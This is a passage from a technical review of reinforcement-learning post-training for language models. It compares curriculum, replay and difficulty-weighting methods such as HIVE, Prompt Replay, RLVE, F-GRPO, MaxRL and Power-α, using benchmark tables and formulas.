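A trainer can also predict pass rates from each problem's history, but this works poorly for problems it rarely samples. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) therefore uses a small model that learns from all problems together. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* keeps a separate estimate for each problem but assumes that the pass rate, p, changes during training. It ranks problems by the expected value of p(1−p), accounting for uncertainty about p. If the best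 estimate of p is 0.95, this value is 0.048 with no uncertainty and 0.080 when the log-odds of success have a standard deviation of 2. A problem that was easy when last sampled can therefore return to training as its estimate becomes less certain.

### Checking old results against the current model

In *Train at the Moving Edge*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that many problems changed between high, low and zero usefulness from step 500 to step 1,000. Their method, HIVE, therefore uses past results only to make a first selection. A problem's chance of selection falls with each consecutive visit on which all its rollouts got the same reward, but a small minimum score means mastered problems can still be selected. HIVE is more likely to choose problems on which the model's earlier solutions had high entropy.

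HIVE then runs the current model over the text of each remaining problem, without generating a solution, and measures the entropy of its predictions. It keeps the half with the highest entropy. This check takes 0.82 seconds per step, compared with about 147 seconds for generating solutions. Uncertainty about a problem's wording is an odd substitute for difficulty, but selecting by it gave an average accuracy of 48.8%, compared with 43.6% to 45.1% for simpler substitutes such as problem length or the density of mathematical symbols.

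The table compares total training time and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. GRESO is an earlier method that relies on past rewards alone.

| Model | Dynamic sampling | PCL | GRESO | HIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 94.2 h, 48.4% | 64.7 h, 46.2% | 63.7 h, 48.1% | 59.5 h, 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.4 h, 60.9% | 63.6 h, 53.6% | 62.9 h, 59.4% | 59.5 h, 60.1% |
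| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 175.8 h, 34.1% | 90.8 h, 31.0% | 89.8 h, 33.9% | 79.7 h, 34.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 101.9 h, 54.1% | 64.0 h, 50.7% | 63.3 h, 54.2% | 59.8 h, 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 198.4 h, 57.8% | 113.5 h, 52.0% | 112.3 h, 58.6% | 85.8 h, 59.7% |

HIVE was 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast as dynamic sampling at similar accuracy. Most of the speedup comes from using past rewards, since HIVE took only 5% to 11% less time than GRESO on four of the five models and 24% less on the fifth. The comparison does not include plain GRPO, which generates fewer rollouts per update than dynamic sampling.

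The accuracy differences are less reliable. Wu and colleagues pick each run's best checkpoint using the same six benchmarks they report, which favours checkpoints that scored well by luck. HIVE's lead over dynamic sampling on the largest model comes almost entirely from MATH-500, where HIVE scored 93.0% and dynamic sampling 82.9%. PCL's deficit on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama comes entirely from one benchmark, AMC.

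### Reusing problems of medium difficulty

Prompt Replay, Baroian and Berger's method, measures difficulty from the rollouts used in training, so it needs no extra ones. After each step, the trainer stores every problem with a pass rate between 0.25 and 0.75. Stored problems can fill up to three quarters of a later batch, starting with those whose pass rates are closest to 0.5, and the rest of the batch is fresh problems. A stored problem must wait ten steps before it can be reused, and it can be reused at most 15 times. The model writes new solutions each time, so the update never relies on old ones.

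Replay gave Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B an early lead that did not last, and in two of the three experiments the baseline eventually scored about 2 points higher than replay. The early gain was largest for Llama, which had more never-solved problems to avoid. In one run with Qwen3-8B, the researchers had to double the number of processors generating rollouts because the solutions were long. Generation was then no longer the bottleneck, so needing fewer rollouts did not shorten training.

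Baroian and Berger also cast doubt on a popular test model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on the same 32 problems at every step, and it did at least as well as when trained on the full 13,000. Earlier research had shown that Qwen2.5 models can improve even with random rewards. Baroian and Berger therefore discarded their own tuning experiments on this model. The same doubt applies to all the SPEED-RL results and to the earlier experiments that trained on a single problem. It applies less to HIVE, which also saved time with Llama.

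### Generating harder problems on demand

A fixed dataset eventually runs out of medium-difficulty problems. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with 400 programs that generate problems and check the answers. Each program has an adjustable difficulty level, such as the length of a list to sort. Training starts at the easiest level. When the model reaches 90% accuracy on the hardest level in use, the program adds the next one. Once a set number of levels is in use, each new level replaces the easiest.

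The trainer tracks accuracy for each level as a whole, so it does not need to estimate the pass rate of any single problem. The drawback is the work of writing the programs, which Zeng and colleagues did by hand after finding that language models could not do it reliably.

To test adaptation, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on sorting and on multiplication, with either adaptive or fixed levels. With only the two easiest levels, the share of mixed groups eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. With levels 0 to 20 or 0 to 100, some groups stayed mixed, but far fewer than with adaptive levels. Adaptive training matched or beat training on levels 0 to 20, even though the test problems came from that same range. When models were trained on 256 programs together, adaptive levels beat fixed levels 0 to 20 for all four models tested.

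In a longer run, RLVE raised a model's average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, while continuing the model's original training raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. The two runs used different problems, so adaptive difficulty is only one possible reason that RLVE achieved a larger gain with less compute.

RLVE generates more easy problems than its description suggests. It samples evenly from the levels in use, and the model has reached 90% on all but the hardest. If four levels are in use, three quarters of the generated problems are easy by Khatri and colleagues' threshold of 0.9. The trainer then discards groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail, but many groups at a 90% pass rate contain both successes and failures. The success of RLVE is therefore evidence against training on levels the model mastered long ago, but little evidence against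 training on levels it has only just mastered.

### How reproducible are difficulty labels?

Most of these methods judge a problem by a handful of rollouts. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.85 has a 27% chance of passing all eight of eight attempts, which makes it look mastered. If pass rates in a dataset were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 39% of the problems solved eight times out of eight would have a true pass rate below 0.9, and only 24% would be above 0.97. Real datasets often contain more problems with pass rates near 1, so eight passes out of eight are a more reliable sign of mastery there than in this example.

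Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured the problem at the hard end. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1,023 MATH problems, and labelled a problem difficult if the model solved at most 10% of its attempts. They then compared the sets of difficult problems from two independent measurements. Their measure of agreement, the Jaccard index, is the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If $q_N(p)$ is the probability that N rollouts label a problem with pass rate p as difficult, and F is the distribution of pass rates in the dataset, the expected agreement is

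$$J_N = \frac{\int q_N(p)^2\,dF(p)}{\int \left[2q_N(p) - q_N(p)^2\right]dF(p)}.$$

This gives an agreement of 0.63 with 8 rollouts per problem and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 takes about 40 rollouts, and reaching 0.90 takes about 242, by extrapolation. The researchers fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 rollouts before measuring the agreement. The results, 0.85 and 0.87, were about 0.03 higher than predicted and within the stated margins. These numbers would differ for another model or dataset because they depend on how many problems lie near the threshold.

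Most of the disagreement comes from sampling rather than from differences between training runs. With 32 rollouts, two measurements of the same model agreed at 0.80, while measurements of models from separate runs agreed at 0.75.

Combining several noisy difficulty labels does not necessarily make the result more reproducible. Chakma and colleagues compared a single estimate from 128 rollouts with a rule that labeled a problem difficult only if it was rated difficult in all four separate blocks of 32. The single estimate was more reproducible, at 0.88 against 0.79. A problem near the threshold is likely to miss it in at least one block, so the stricter rule keeps mainly the hardest problems.

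### Do resistant problems really fail to improve?

Chen and colleagues claim that some hard problems are "unlearnable". Chakma and colleagues trained the model five times and tracked its reward on Chen and colleagues' three groups of problems. In the main run, the average reward rose by 0.38 per 100 updates on easy problems, 0.11 on learnable ones and 0.04 on those labelled unlearnable. Reward on the "unlearnable" problems rose in all five runs, at roughly a third of the rate for learnable ones.

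The resistant group's average pass rate rose by 12 to 13 points in every run when measured directly before and after training, with 256 rollouts per problem. Its final average was therefore above the 10% limit in Chen and colleagues' definition. However, the new runs differed from the original ones in several ways, such as capping solutions at 1,024 tokens instead of 5,120 and using smaller batches.

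The group's membership depended heavily on the rule for combining runs. From the same 292 hard problems, the original rule selected 74 across five runs, while a looser rule selected 228. The original rule excludes any problem that earned no reward in at least one run, but the model later solved 116 of the 218 excluded problems at least once in 128 attempts.

Chakma and colleagues also re-examined the finding that easy problems have more similar gradients than resistant ones. Easy problems yield more correct rollouts, with a median of 65 out of 200 against 8 for resistant problems. Averaging over more rollouts removes more noise, which makes gradients look more alike. In the group they compared, the similarity among easy problems was 2.33 times that among resistant ones. When they used 11 correct rollouts for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.54 (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.88). Only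 28 of the 71 resistant problems had enough correct rollouts for this test, and they were among the easier resistant problems.

The same data bear on whether easy problems are redundant. The cosine similarity among easy problems fell from 0.33 with about 64 correct rollouts per problem to 0.14 with 11 and 0.06 with four. If the noise in different rollouts is independent, the similarity with K rollouts should follow

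$$\cos_K = \frac{c}{1 + a/K},$$

where c is the similarity without noise and a measures the amount of noise. Fitting this to the values for 4 and 64 rollouts gives c ≈ 0.46 and a ≈ 26, and it correctly predicts 0.14 for 11. A typical group of eight has at most eight correct rollouts, for which the similarity is only about 0.11. Two easy problems may therefore teach much the same thing over many updates, while their gradients in a single update are mostly unrelated noise. A second easy problem then still helps to average out that noise.

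### Does a bad label harm training?

Chakma and colleagues tested whether unstable labels matter in practice by removing hard problems before training. One filter removed the 218 problems that all five earlier runs labelled difficult, and another removed the 404 that at least one run labelled difficult. For comparison, they also removed equal numbers of problems at random. They estimated the usable signal as the expected number of mixed groups in one pass through the data. The table shows average accuracy (%) over five runs of 120 updates each.

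| Problems removed | Usable signal removed | 500 held-out problems | 2,000 other held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 31.40 | 45.06 |
| 218 labelled difficult by all runs | 5.0% | 31.20 | 44.99 |
| 218 at random | 21.8% | 31.21 | 44.74 |
| 404 labelled difficult by any run | 27.6% | 30.95 | 44.98 |
| 404 at random | 39.9% | 30.83 | 44.48 |

The two difficulty filters removed very different amounts of signal, yet the resulting models differed by at most 0.25 points. The experiment was designed to detect differences of about 0.9 points, so it could have missed a smaller effect. Giving Prompt Replay more accurate labels reduced their disagreement with a more thorough measurement from 6.7% to 4.9%, but accuracy changed by less than 0.8 points.

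Only removing 404 random problems clearly lowered accuracy, by nearly 0.6 points on both tests. Random removal also takes out easy and medium problems, which may be why it did more harm than removing 404 difficult ones. But the model solved many of those "easy" problems well under half the time, so the result does not show what saturated problems contribute.

### What this means for removing easy problems

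The experiment gives little direct evidence about filters that remove easy problems. Of the 218 problems that the smaller filter removed, 83% had an average pass rate of zero, so training would have discarded their groups anyway. A filter that removes every problem solved eight times out of eight also removes some problems with a true pass rate of 0.85 or 0.9, which can still produce groups with both correct and incorrect answers.

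Estimates of a problem's pass rate p have as much sampling error at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.1. The common rule of removing a problem if every attempt succeeds is also hard to reproduce. If pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every problem were tested twice with eight rollouts each time, only 36% of the problems removed by at least one test would be removed by both. With 16 rollouts per test, the figure would be 35%. More rollouts do not help because they also make the rule stricter, which moves the borderline closer to p = 1. With a fixed threshold, such as a pass rate of at least 0.9, extra rollouts do eventually make the removed set more reproducible.

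A stricter rule can still be useful if the aim is to remove only saturated problems. Three consecutive visits with all eight rollouts correct would happen 2% of the time at p = 0.85 and 79% at p = 0.99. But the model changes between visits. Without replay, a problem in Baroian and Berger's smaller dataset comes up about once every 400 updates. At 16 rollouts per visit, the trainer would need three visits to collect the 40 rollouts that gave an agreement of 0.80 in Chakma and colleagues' experiment. The oldest results would then be about 800 updates out of date.

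Labels this uncertain are better for skipping a problem temporarily than for removing it permanently. If the trainer skips a problem by mistake, it loses a few useful groups and can correct the error the next time it samples that problem.

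## Does giving easy problems less weight in the update help?

Filters and curricula change which problems the model practises on. A trainer can instead sample every problem as before and give the easy ones less weight in the loss. This needs no records from earlier steps, because the trainer can estimate a problem's pass rate from its current group of rollouts. A problem that looks easy by luck gets its normal weight back the next time it is sampled. The method still generates the same number of rollouts, so it helps only if they produce a better model.

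GRPO and Dr. GRPO already give easy problems less weight than medium ones, so the experiments here test whether the weight should fall further.

### Where each method puts its weight

A problem's expected update is c(p)p(1−p) times the contrast between its correct and wrong rollouts, and the trainer can choose only c(p). Several recent methods use a c(p) that gives hard problems more influence. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the GRPO advantage by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where γ sets how fast the weight falls as p rises. MaxRL, the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, sets c(p) = 1/p. Heckel and colleagues compare four weights, Linear-R, Sqrt-R, Plateau-R and Uniform-R, and Decugis and colleagues study the Power-α family. The table gives the weights for large groups.

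| Method | Weight on the expected update | Pass rate at the peak | Weight at p = 0.9 relative to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | √(p(1−p)) | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Dr. GRPO | p(1−p) | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 | (1−p)√p | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| F-GRPO, γ = 1 | (1−p)√(p(1−p)) | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| MaxRL and Linear-R | 1−p | near 0 | 0.20 |
| Sqrt-R | √(1−p) | near 0 | 0.45 |
| Plateau-R | 0.5 up to p = 0.5, then √(p(1−p)) | flat up to 0.5 | 0.60 |
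| Uniform-R | 1 | none | 1.00 |
| Power-α, α = 2 | p(1−p)² | 0.33 | 0.07 |

In practice, MaxRL's weight peaks well above p = 0, because a small group seldom contains a correct rollout for a very hard problem. Decugis and colleagues derive the exact c(p) for groups of G rollouts, which gives a weight of $(1-p)\,(1-(1-p)^{G-1})$. This weight peaks at p = 0.26 for groups of eight and 0.17 for groups of 16.

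### Rare solutions that a small group misses

Plyusov and colleagues start from problems with several correct solutions, some of them rare. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p, and solves it in one particular rare way with probability τ. A group of N rollouts changes the model without containing the rare solution with probability

$$(1-\tau)^N - (p-\tau)^N - (1-p)^N.$$

The first term is the chance that a group lacks the rare solution, and the other two subtract the cases where the group is all correct or all wrong. An update on one of the remaining groups makes the sampled correct solutions more likely, and the rare one can lose probability even as the pass rate rises. For p = 0.9 and τ = 0.02, the chance of drawing such a group is 18% with two rollouts, 49% with eight, 51% with 32 and 8% with 128. The risk is highest for groups of ordinary size because very small groups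 seldom change the model on this problem and very large ones usually include the rare solution.

The formula does not single out easy problems. With eight rollouts and the same τ, the chance is 84% at p = 0.5 but 49% at p = 0.9, because an easy problem produces fewer mixed groups. Plyusov and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not directly give a usable weight, so they use the group's success rate as a stand-in for how much correct behaviour the group has already exposed.

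The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on DeepScaleR with various group sizes. The scores are averages (%) over six mathematics benchmarks and over three other tests, which cover science questions, instruction following and logic puzzles.

| Training | Maths, pass@1 | Maths, pass@256 | Other tests, pass@1 | Other tests, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.9 | 70.5 | 9.3 | 70.7 |
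| GRPO, 2 rollouts | 36.2 | 75.0 | 18.0 | 67.3 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 37.3 | 64.1 | 17.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, 32 rollouts | 39.2 | 70.1 | 17.7 | 61.7 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | 16.4 | 57.9 |
| F-GRPO, 8 rollouts | 38.6 | 70.3 | 19.2 | 63.3 |

With eight rollouts, F-GRPO raised pass@256 in mathematics from GRPO's 64.1 to 70.3 and pass@1 from 37.3 to 38.6. It matched the coverage that GRPO reached with 32 rollouts. But the starting model also had a pass@256 of 70.3, so the new weight prevented a loss of coverage without increasing it.

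Most of F-GRPO's gain in mathematical coverage comes from changing the model less. F-GRPO makes the average advantage smaller, so Plyusov and colleagues also ran plain GRPO with its learning rate lowered by the same factor. That alone recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points of pass@256 in mathematics, but only 2.0 of the 7.4 points on the other tests and less than half of the gain in pass@1. The benefit on other tasks is harder to explain this way. Other ways of restraining the model also worked. A penalty for moving away from the starting model gave a pass@256 of 72.0 in mathematics, though its pass@1 of 37.2 was no better than plain GRPO's.

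Plyusov and colleagues combined the weight with GRPO, with *DAPO* and with CISPO, another group-relative algorithm, on three models each. Coverage improved in all nine combinations, with average pass@256 in mathematics rising by between 0.3 and 8.1 points, and average pass@1 never fell. They tuned γ separately for each combination and chose 0.5 in seven of the nine.

A maze experiment casts doubt on the original explanation. Each maze had exactly one path that counted as correct, so there were no rare alternatives to lose. GRPO's pass@k still fell during training, and F-GRPO reduced the drop. Across group sizes, final pass@1 was 74% to 94% with F-GRPO and 66% to 76% with GRPO. The weight must have helped here by shifting training effort from some mazes to others, though it may also affect variety within problems that have several correct solutions.

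### Maximizing the logarithm of the pass rate

MaxRL comes from a different starting point. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average pass rate, so raising a problem from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as much as raising another from 0.90 to 0.95. MaxRL maximizes the average of log p, the objective used to train ordinary classifiers, and the first improvement then counts 13 times as much as the second. The two objectives are related through pass@k:

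$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of this sum. A group of limited size can estimate only the first few terms, so a larger group changes the objective as well as reducing noise. *RL2ML* (2026) introduces other objectives with the same exact match between group size and objective.

A one-line code change divides each advantage by the group's mean reward. If seven of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one gets +0.14 and the wrong one gets −1. If only one of eight is correct, it gets +7 and each wrong one gets −1. The correct rollouts of the hard problem therefore have seven times the total weight of those of the easy problem, whereas under GRPO the two groups have equal weight.

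Giving easy problems less weight can slow early improvement. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the data. GRPO and RLOO improved faster at first and reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 passes and ended with a higher pass@1. For much of the run, its pass@k also stayed above the starting model's, while theirs fell far below it. A developer with only enough compute for 10 passes would have done better with the standard weights.

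Results were more favourable with larger models. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts each. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to GRPO's or better, and its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the starting model's in seven of eight comparisons. The GRPO models needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many attempts per problem to reach the same coverage. MaxRL therefore reduces the compute needed to use the model, though not to train it, and only if a program can pick out the correct attempt.

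### What should happen to problems with no correct rollout?

Linear-R and MaxRL use the same advantage except when every rollout in a group is wrong. MaxRL skips such groups, which its developers found worked better. Linear-R keeps them and gives every rollout an advantage of −1. Heckel and colleagues found that, at least with Plateau-R, skipping all-wrong groups made training less stable and lowered the final accuracy.

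The extra groups add little to the expected update. For a problem that the model almost never solves, including them raises the average weight from G−1 to G, about 7% with 16 rollouts. If they help, the reason is more plausibly the same as for training on wrong rollouts, which works only when the model can find better answers. That condition could also explain why the two teams disagree. On GSM8K, where the starting model solved 1.3% of the problems, Heckel and colleagues themselves had to ignore these groups for the first 50 to 100 steps because they dominated the gradient.

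Their four experiments divide by starting ability. In two of them the model began with almost no success:

- Qwen2.5-3B learned to combine given numbers into an equation with a set result. All methods reached about 74% accuracy after 150 to 200 steps. Heckel and colleagues report that Linear-R and Plateau-R then went on to about 80%, while GRPO, RLOO and Uniform-R levelled off. Three separate runs of Linear-R agreed.
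- Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K, and Plateau-R finished slightly ahead of GRPO.

In the other two, the models already solved 30% to 40% of the problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 38% to between 53% and 56% on MATH under every method, and the choice of method also made no difference for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters on *DAPO*'s mathematics problems. Heckel and colleagues point out that by step 90 on MATH, the model had hardly any problems left that it solved rarely but not never, so giving such problems extra weight could have little effect.

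Plateau-R reached 80% on the equation task with extra weight on hard problems, even though it gives problems above p = 0.5 exactly the same weight as GRPO. But comparing it with Uniform-R suggests that the balance between easy and hard problems matters too. The two methods' weights differ only by a constant factor of two below p = 0.5, but Uniform-R gives easier problems much more weight, and it reached only 74%. This comparison is the closest that any of these experiments comes to changing the weight of easy problems alone, although the factor of two also changes the size of the update, and the two methods may differ on groups with no correct rollout.

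Heckel and colleagues also ask which weight is best in theory. They model the pass rate p of one problem as rising at the rate c(p)p(1−p), where c(p) is the weight, and fix the total weight between the starting and target pass rates. GRPO's weight then reaches the target in the fewest updates. If time is measured instead by the number of rollouts needed to find a correct solution, which grows as 1/p, Sqrt-R is best.

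The second result depends on leaving out the time the trainer spends waiting for a wrong rollout on an easy problem, which grows as 1/(1−p). Adding that wait to the same calculation makes Uniform-R the best choice, but Uniform-R did no better than GRPO in the experiment. The calculation also treats each problem in isolation, so it cannot account for what training on one problem teaches the language model about another.

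### Changing the difficulty weight and nothing else

Many of these methods change several things at once. Training for pass@8, for example, can move weight to hard problems, ignore wrong rollouts and shrink the update, all in one formula. Decugis and colleagues therefore separate the difficulty weight c(p) from the baseline, which sets the balance between correct and wrong rollouts. Power-α changes only the difficulty weight. It multiplies the Dr. GRPO advantage by $(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$, so the weight on a problem becomes

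$$p\,(1-p)^{\alpha}, \qquad \text{with its peak at } p = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}.$$

Correct and wrong rollouts still carry equal total weight. A constant factor keeps the maximum weight at 0.25, as in Dr. GRPO, so raising α does not simply shrink the updates. With α = 2, a problem at p = 0.9 gets about a sixth of its Dr. GRPO weight, and a problem at p = 0.1 gets 1.5 times its Dr. GRPO weight.

The models were trained on competitive programming. The table gives accuracy (%) on LiveCodeBench v6, including for FADE, which adjusts the weights during training.

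| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B, pass@1 | Qwen 2.5 7B, pass@100 | CWM 32B, pass@1 | CWM 32B, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.2 | 52.2 | 37.5 | 69.0 |
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Power-α, α = 2 | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

For the smaller model, giving easy problems less weight raised both measures by about three points. For the larger model, both fell slightly, and where Decugis and colleagues report an uncertainty, the drop is within it. They compare each method at its own plateau, which the smaller model reached after 20,000 steps with Dr. GRPO and 50,000 with Power-α. Because Power-α took longer, its better result is evidence that it reaches higher final performance, not that it learns faster.

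Among the methods tested on this benchmark, pass@100 was highest when the weight peaked at a pass rate between 0.25 and 0.4. Plyusov and colleagues usually chose a value of γ that puts the peak at 0.33, within this range. Moving the peak to a much lower pass rate puts more of the update on problems with only one or two correct rollouts per group, where the signal is noisy.

### Which problems move during training?

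To see how a weight changes what the model learns, Decugis and colleagues followed the pass rate of each problem. They used log-odds, $\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at p = 0.5 and about ±2.2 at p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. They then fitted a straight line to the change over a stretch of training:

$$\ell_{\text{after}} = \Lambda + \nu\,\ell_{\text{before}} + \text{noise}.$$

The shift Λ is the improvement that all problems share. The stretch ν is 1 if every problem gains the same log-odds, and above 1 if easier problems gain more. With a shift of 1, a problem at p = 0.1 rises to 0.23 when ν = 1, but only to 0.15 when ν = 1.23.

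Training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on software engineering tasks with Dr. GRPO produced a measured stretch of 1.23. The predicted stretch from the weights alone is 1.19. Dr. GRPO's weight peaks at p = 0.5, and most tasks started below that, so the easier ones were nearer the peak and moved faster. With Power-α at α = 2 and with MaxRL, the stretch was about 1 or lower.

The stretch affects how much a model gains from repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the share of unsolved tasks falls roughly as $k^{-b}$ with the number of attempts k. The slope b was 0.39 before training, 0.34 after Dr. GRPO, 0.37 after MaxRL and 0.39 after Power-α. At a slope of 0.39, doubling the attempts removes 24% of the remaining failures, compared with 21% at 0.34. But Dr. GRPO also produced the largest shift, which raises pass@k for every k, so its lower slope is a disadvantage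 mainly when the model gets many attempts.

In this experiment, the easier problems are mostly the ones with success rates closer to 0.5. If most problems in the training set started above 0.5, Dr. GRPO would favour the harder ones, and the same theory predicts that the stretch would be below 1. The measured stretch is therefore not evidence that saturated problems take up too much of the update.

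Most of the improvement in this run came from transfer between problems, and the model did as well on training problems it was seeing for the first time as on those it had already trained on. It is therefore surprising that the calculation predicted the stretch well, since it assumes the model learns each problem separately. One possible explanation is that training on a problem mostly helps with others of similar difficulty, which Decugis and colleagues assume when they treat such problems as a single task. If so, dropping a few easy problems would do little harm, but giving all of them almost no weight could slow learning on the whole group.

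### Should the weight return to easier problems later?

A fixed emphasis on hard problems gets worse with time. As the model improves, the problems that it still fails include more with wrong answer keys or beyond its ability, so a growing share of the update is noise. FADE therefore sets

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p},$$

where $\hat p$ is a running average of the pass rate over recent batches. The peak then always sits at $\hat p$. At an average pass rate of 0.2, α is 4 and a problem at p = 0.9 counts for almost nothing. At 0.5, α is 1 and the weight is Dr. GRPO's. At 0.75, α is 1/3, and a problem at p = 0.9 gets slightly more weight than one at p = 0.5. Late in a successful run, FADE thus treats fairly easy problems as the most useful ones. It also penalizes wrong rollouts more strongly when entropy falls below a target.

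The smaller model plateaued after 30,000 steps with FADE, sooner than with Power-α but later than with Dr. GRPO. FADE had the best scores on LiveCodeBench v6. On the older v5, Power-α matched FADE for the smaller model, with a pass@1 of 56.3% to FADE's 56.1%.

The moving peak may explain little of this. Decugis and colleagues ran a comparison that replaced the adaptive rules with smooth curves fitted to a FADE run of the smaller model. In those curves, α falls only from 2.0 to 1.92, which moves the peak from a pass rate of 0.333 to 0.343. FADE's advantage over a fixed α of 2 in such a run therefore probably comes mainly from the entropy rule. The return to easier problems is a sensible prediction of the theory, but testing it properly requires a run in which the average pass rate climbs well above one half.

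### Can less weight on easy problems lower ordinary accuracy?

For whole-number values of α, Power-α is the same as training for pass@α, apart from a constant factor. It is therefore open to an objection that Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, raise against pass@k training in general. The gradient of pass@k for one problem is

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

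On any single problem, a step that improves pass@k also improves pass@1. The two goals conflict only when a step that helps one problem harms another, which is called negative interference. Barakat and colleagues define a problem's agreement, a(x), as the inner product of the gradient of its success rate, p, and the gradient of average accuracy. A step for pass@k lowers average accuracy exactly when the average of a(x), weighted by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, is negative.

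An invented example shows how this can happen. In it, 90% of the problems have p = 0.9 and an agreement of +1, and the rest have p = 0.1 and an agreement of −2. With equal weights the average is 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7, so accuracy rises. Training for pass@2 multiplies the easy problems by 0.2 and the hard ones by 1.8, which makes the average 0.18 − 0.36 = −0.18, so accuracy falls even though pass@2 rises. MaxRL and F-GRPO carry the same risk, because they also take weight away from easy problems whose gradients were keeping average accuracy from falling.

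Most results so far do not show this harm. Plyusov and colleagues found no drop in average mathematics pass@1 in nine combinations, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO, and Power-α improved the smaller programming model. These comparisons of finished runs cannot rule out conflict at individual steps, but they show that it need not make the final model worse. The weights are also mild. At p = 0.9, the pass@2 weight is a fifth of its value at p = 0.5, while the pass@8 weight is about 1/78,000 of its value at p = 0.5. When Decugis and colleagues used a pass@8 method on the smaller model, pass@1 on LiveCodeBench v6 was 33.8%, below Dr. GRPO's 37.4%. That method also ignores wrong rollouts, so its difficulty weight may not be the cause.

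The larger model did show the predicted pattern on mathematics when Decugis and colleagues tested it on AIME, although it had trained only on programming. The asymmetric variant in the table multiplies the advantages of correct rollouts by 1−p and those of wrong rollouts by p. Its expected update gives easy problems about as much relative weight as GRPO does.

| Method (CWM 32B) | Weight at p = 0.9 relative to p = 0.5 | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@100 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@100 |
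|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-α, α = 2 | 0.07 | 41.2 | 91.7 | 27.4 | 84.6 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.36 | 58.4 | 94.9 | 46.1 | 80.0 |
| Asymmetric variant | 0.59 | 70.3 | 93.3 | 58.7 | 83.3 |

In both years, pass@1 rises with the weight on easy problems. It is 29 and 31 points higher at the highest weight than at the lowest, several times the stated uncertainty of about five points. On AIME 2025, Power-α gave the best pass@100 and the worst pass@1, the trade-off that Barakat and colleagues describe.

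The loss could have causes other than interference between training problems. It appeared in a subject outside the training set, while accuracy on programming hardly changed. The asymmetric variant also shifts weight towards correct rollouts on hard problems and towards wrong rollouts on easy ones. The pattern did not hold for the smaller model, which had a higher pass@1 with Power-α than with Dr. GRPO on both exams (41.8% against 37.9%, and 26.6% against 24.6%). To settle the cause, someone would have to measure whether the gradients of easy and hard problems oppose each other in the larger model.

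## What is lost when easy problems are removed?

Removing a problem cuts its weight to zero, so any harm from down-weighting should be greatest here. A model might lose the chance to learn from its rare mistakes, forget how to solve problems it no longer practises, or drift towards longer solutions. It might also miss something it could have learned even from groups without a mistake. Few experiments test for these losses by removing easy problems. Most add something to ordinary training instead, so they give only indirect evidence about the harm from removal.

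### Starting from a mistake

Kim and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B 32 attempts at each problem in two mathematics collections, and picked 1,000 problems that it solved exactly 31 times. Their method, failure-prefix conditioning, makes the remaining mistakes easier to reach:

1. Keep the one wrong solution to each problem.
2. Cut it off after 10% of its length, after 20%, and so on up to 90%.
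3. Have the model finish the solution 32 times from each of the nine cuts, and record how often it still reaches the right answer.
4. Choose the cut with a success rate closest to 50%.
5. Train with GRPO as usual, but start every rollout from that cut instead of from the bare question.

Before training, the model averaged 40.6% on five mathematics benchmarks. Training with ordinary GRPO on the 1,000 saturated problems raised this average by 0.1 points, while training on 1,000 problems that the model solved half the time raised it by 2.6. Training the model to continue from the beginnings of wrong solutions to the saturated problems raised it by 2.8.

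This evidence partly supports both hypotheses. Ordinary sampling wasted nearly all the rollouts on saturated problems, as the signal-efficiency hypothesis predicts. But when rollouts began near a mistake, the model learned as much from these problems as from medium-difficulty ones, so they did contain useful signal.

The 0.1-point gain may understate what ordinary training can gain from saturated problems. With 16 rollouts, GRPO's average weight on a problem with a pass rate of 31/32 is about 22% of its weight on one with a pass rate of 1/2. If gains were proportional to weight, the saturated problems would have added about 0.6 points. Two of the benchmarks are 30-question exams, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size.

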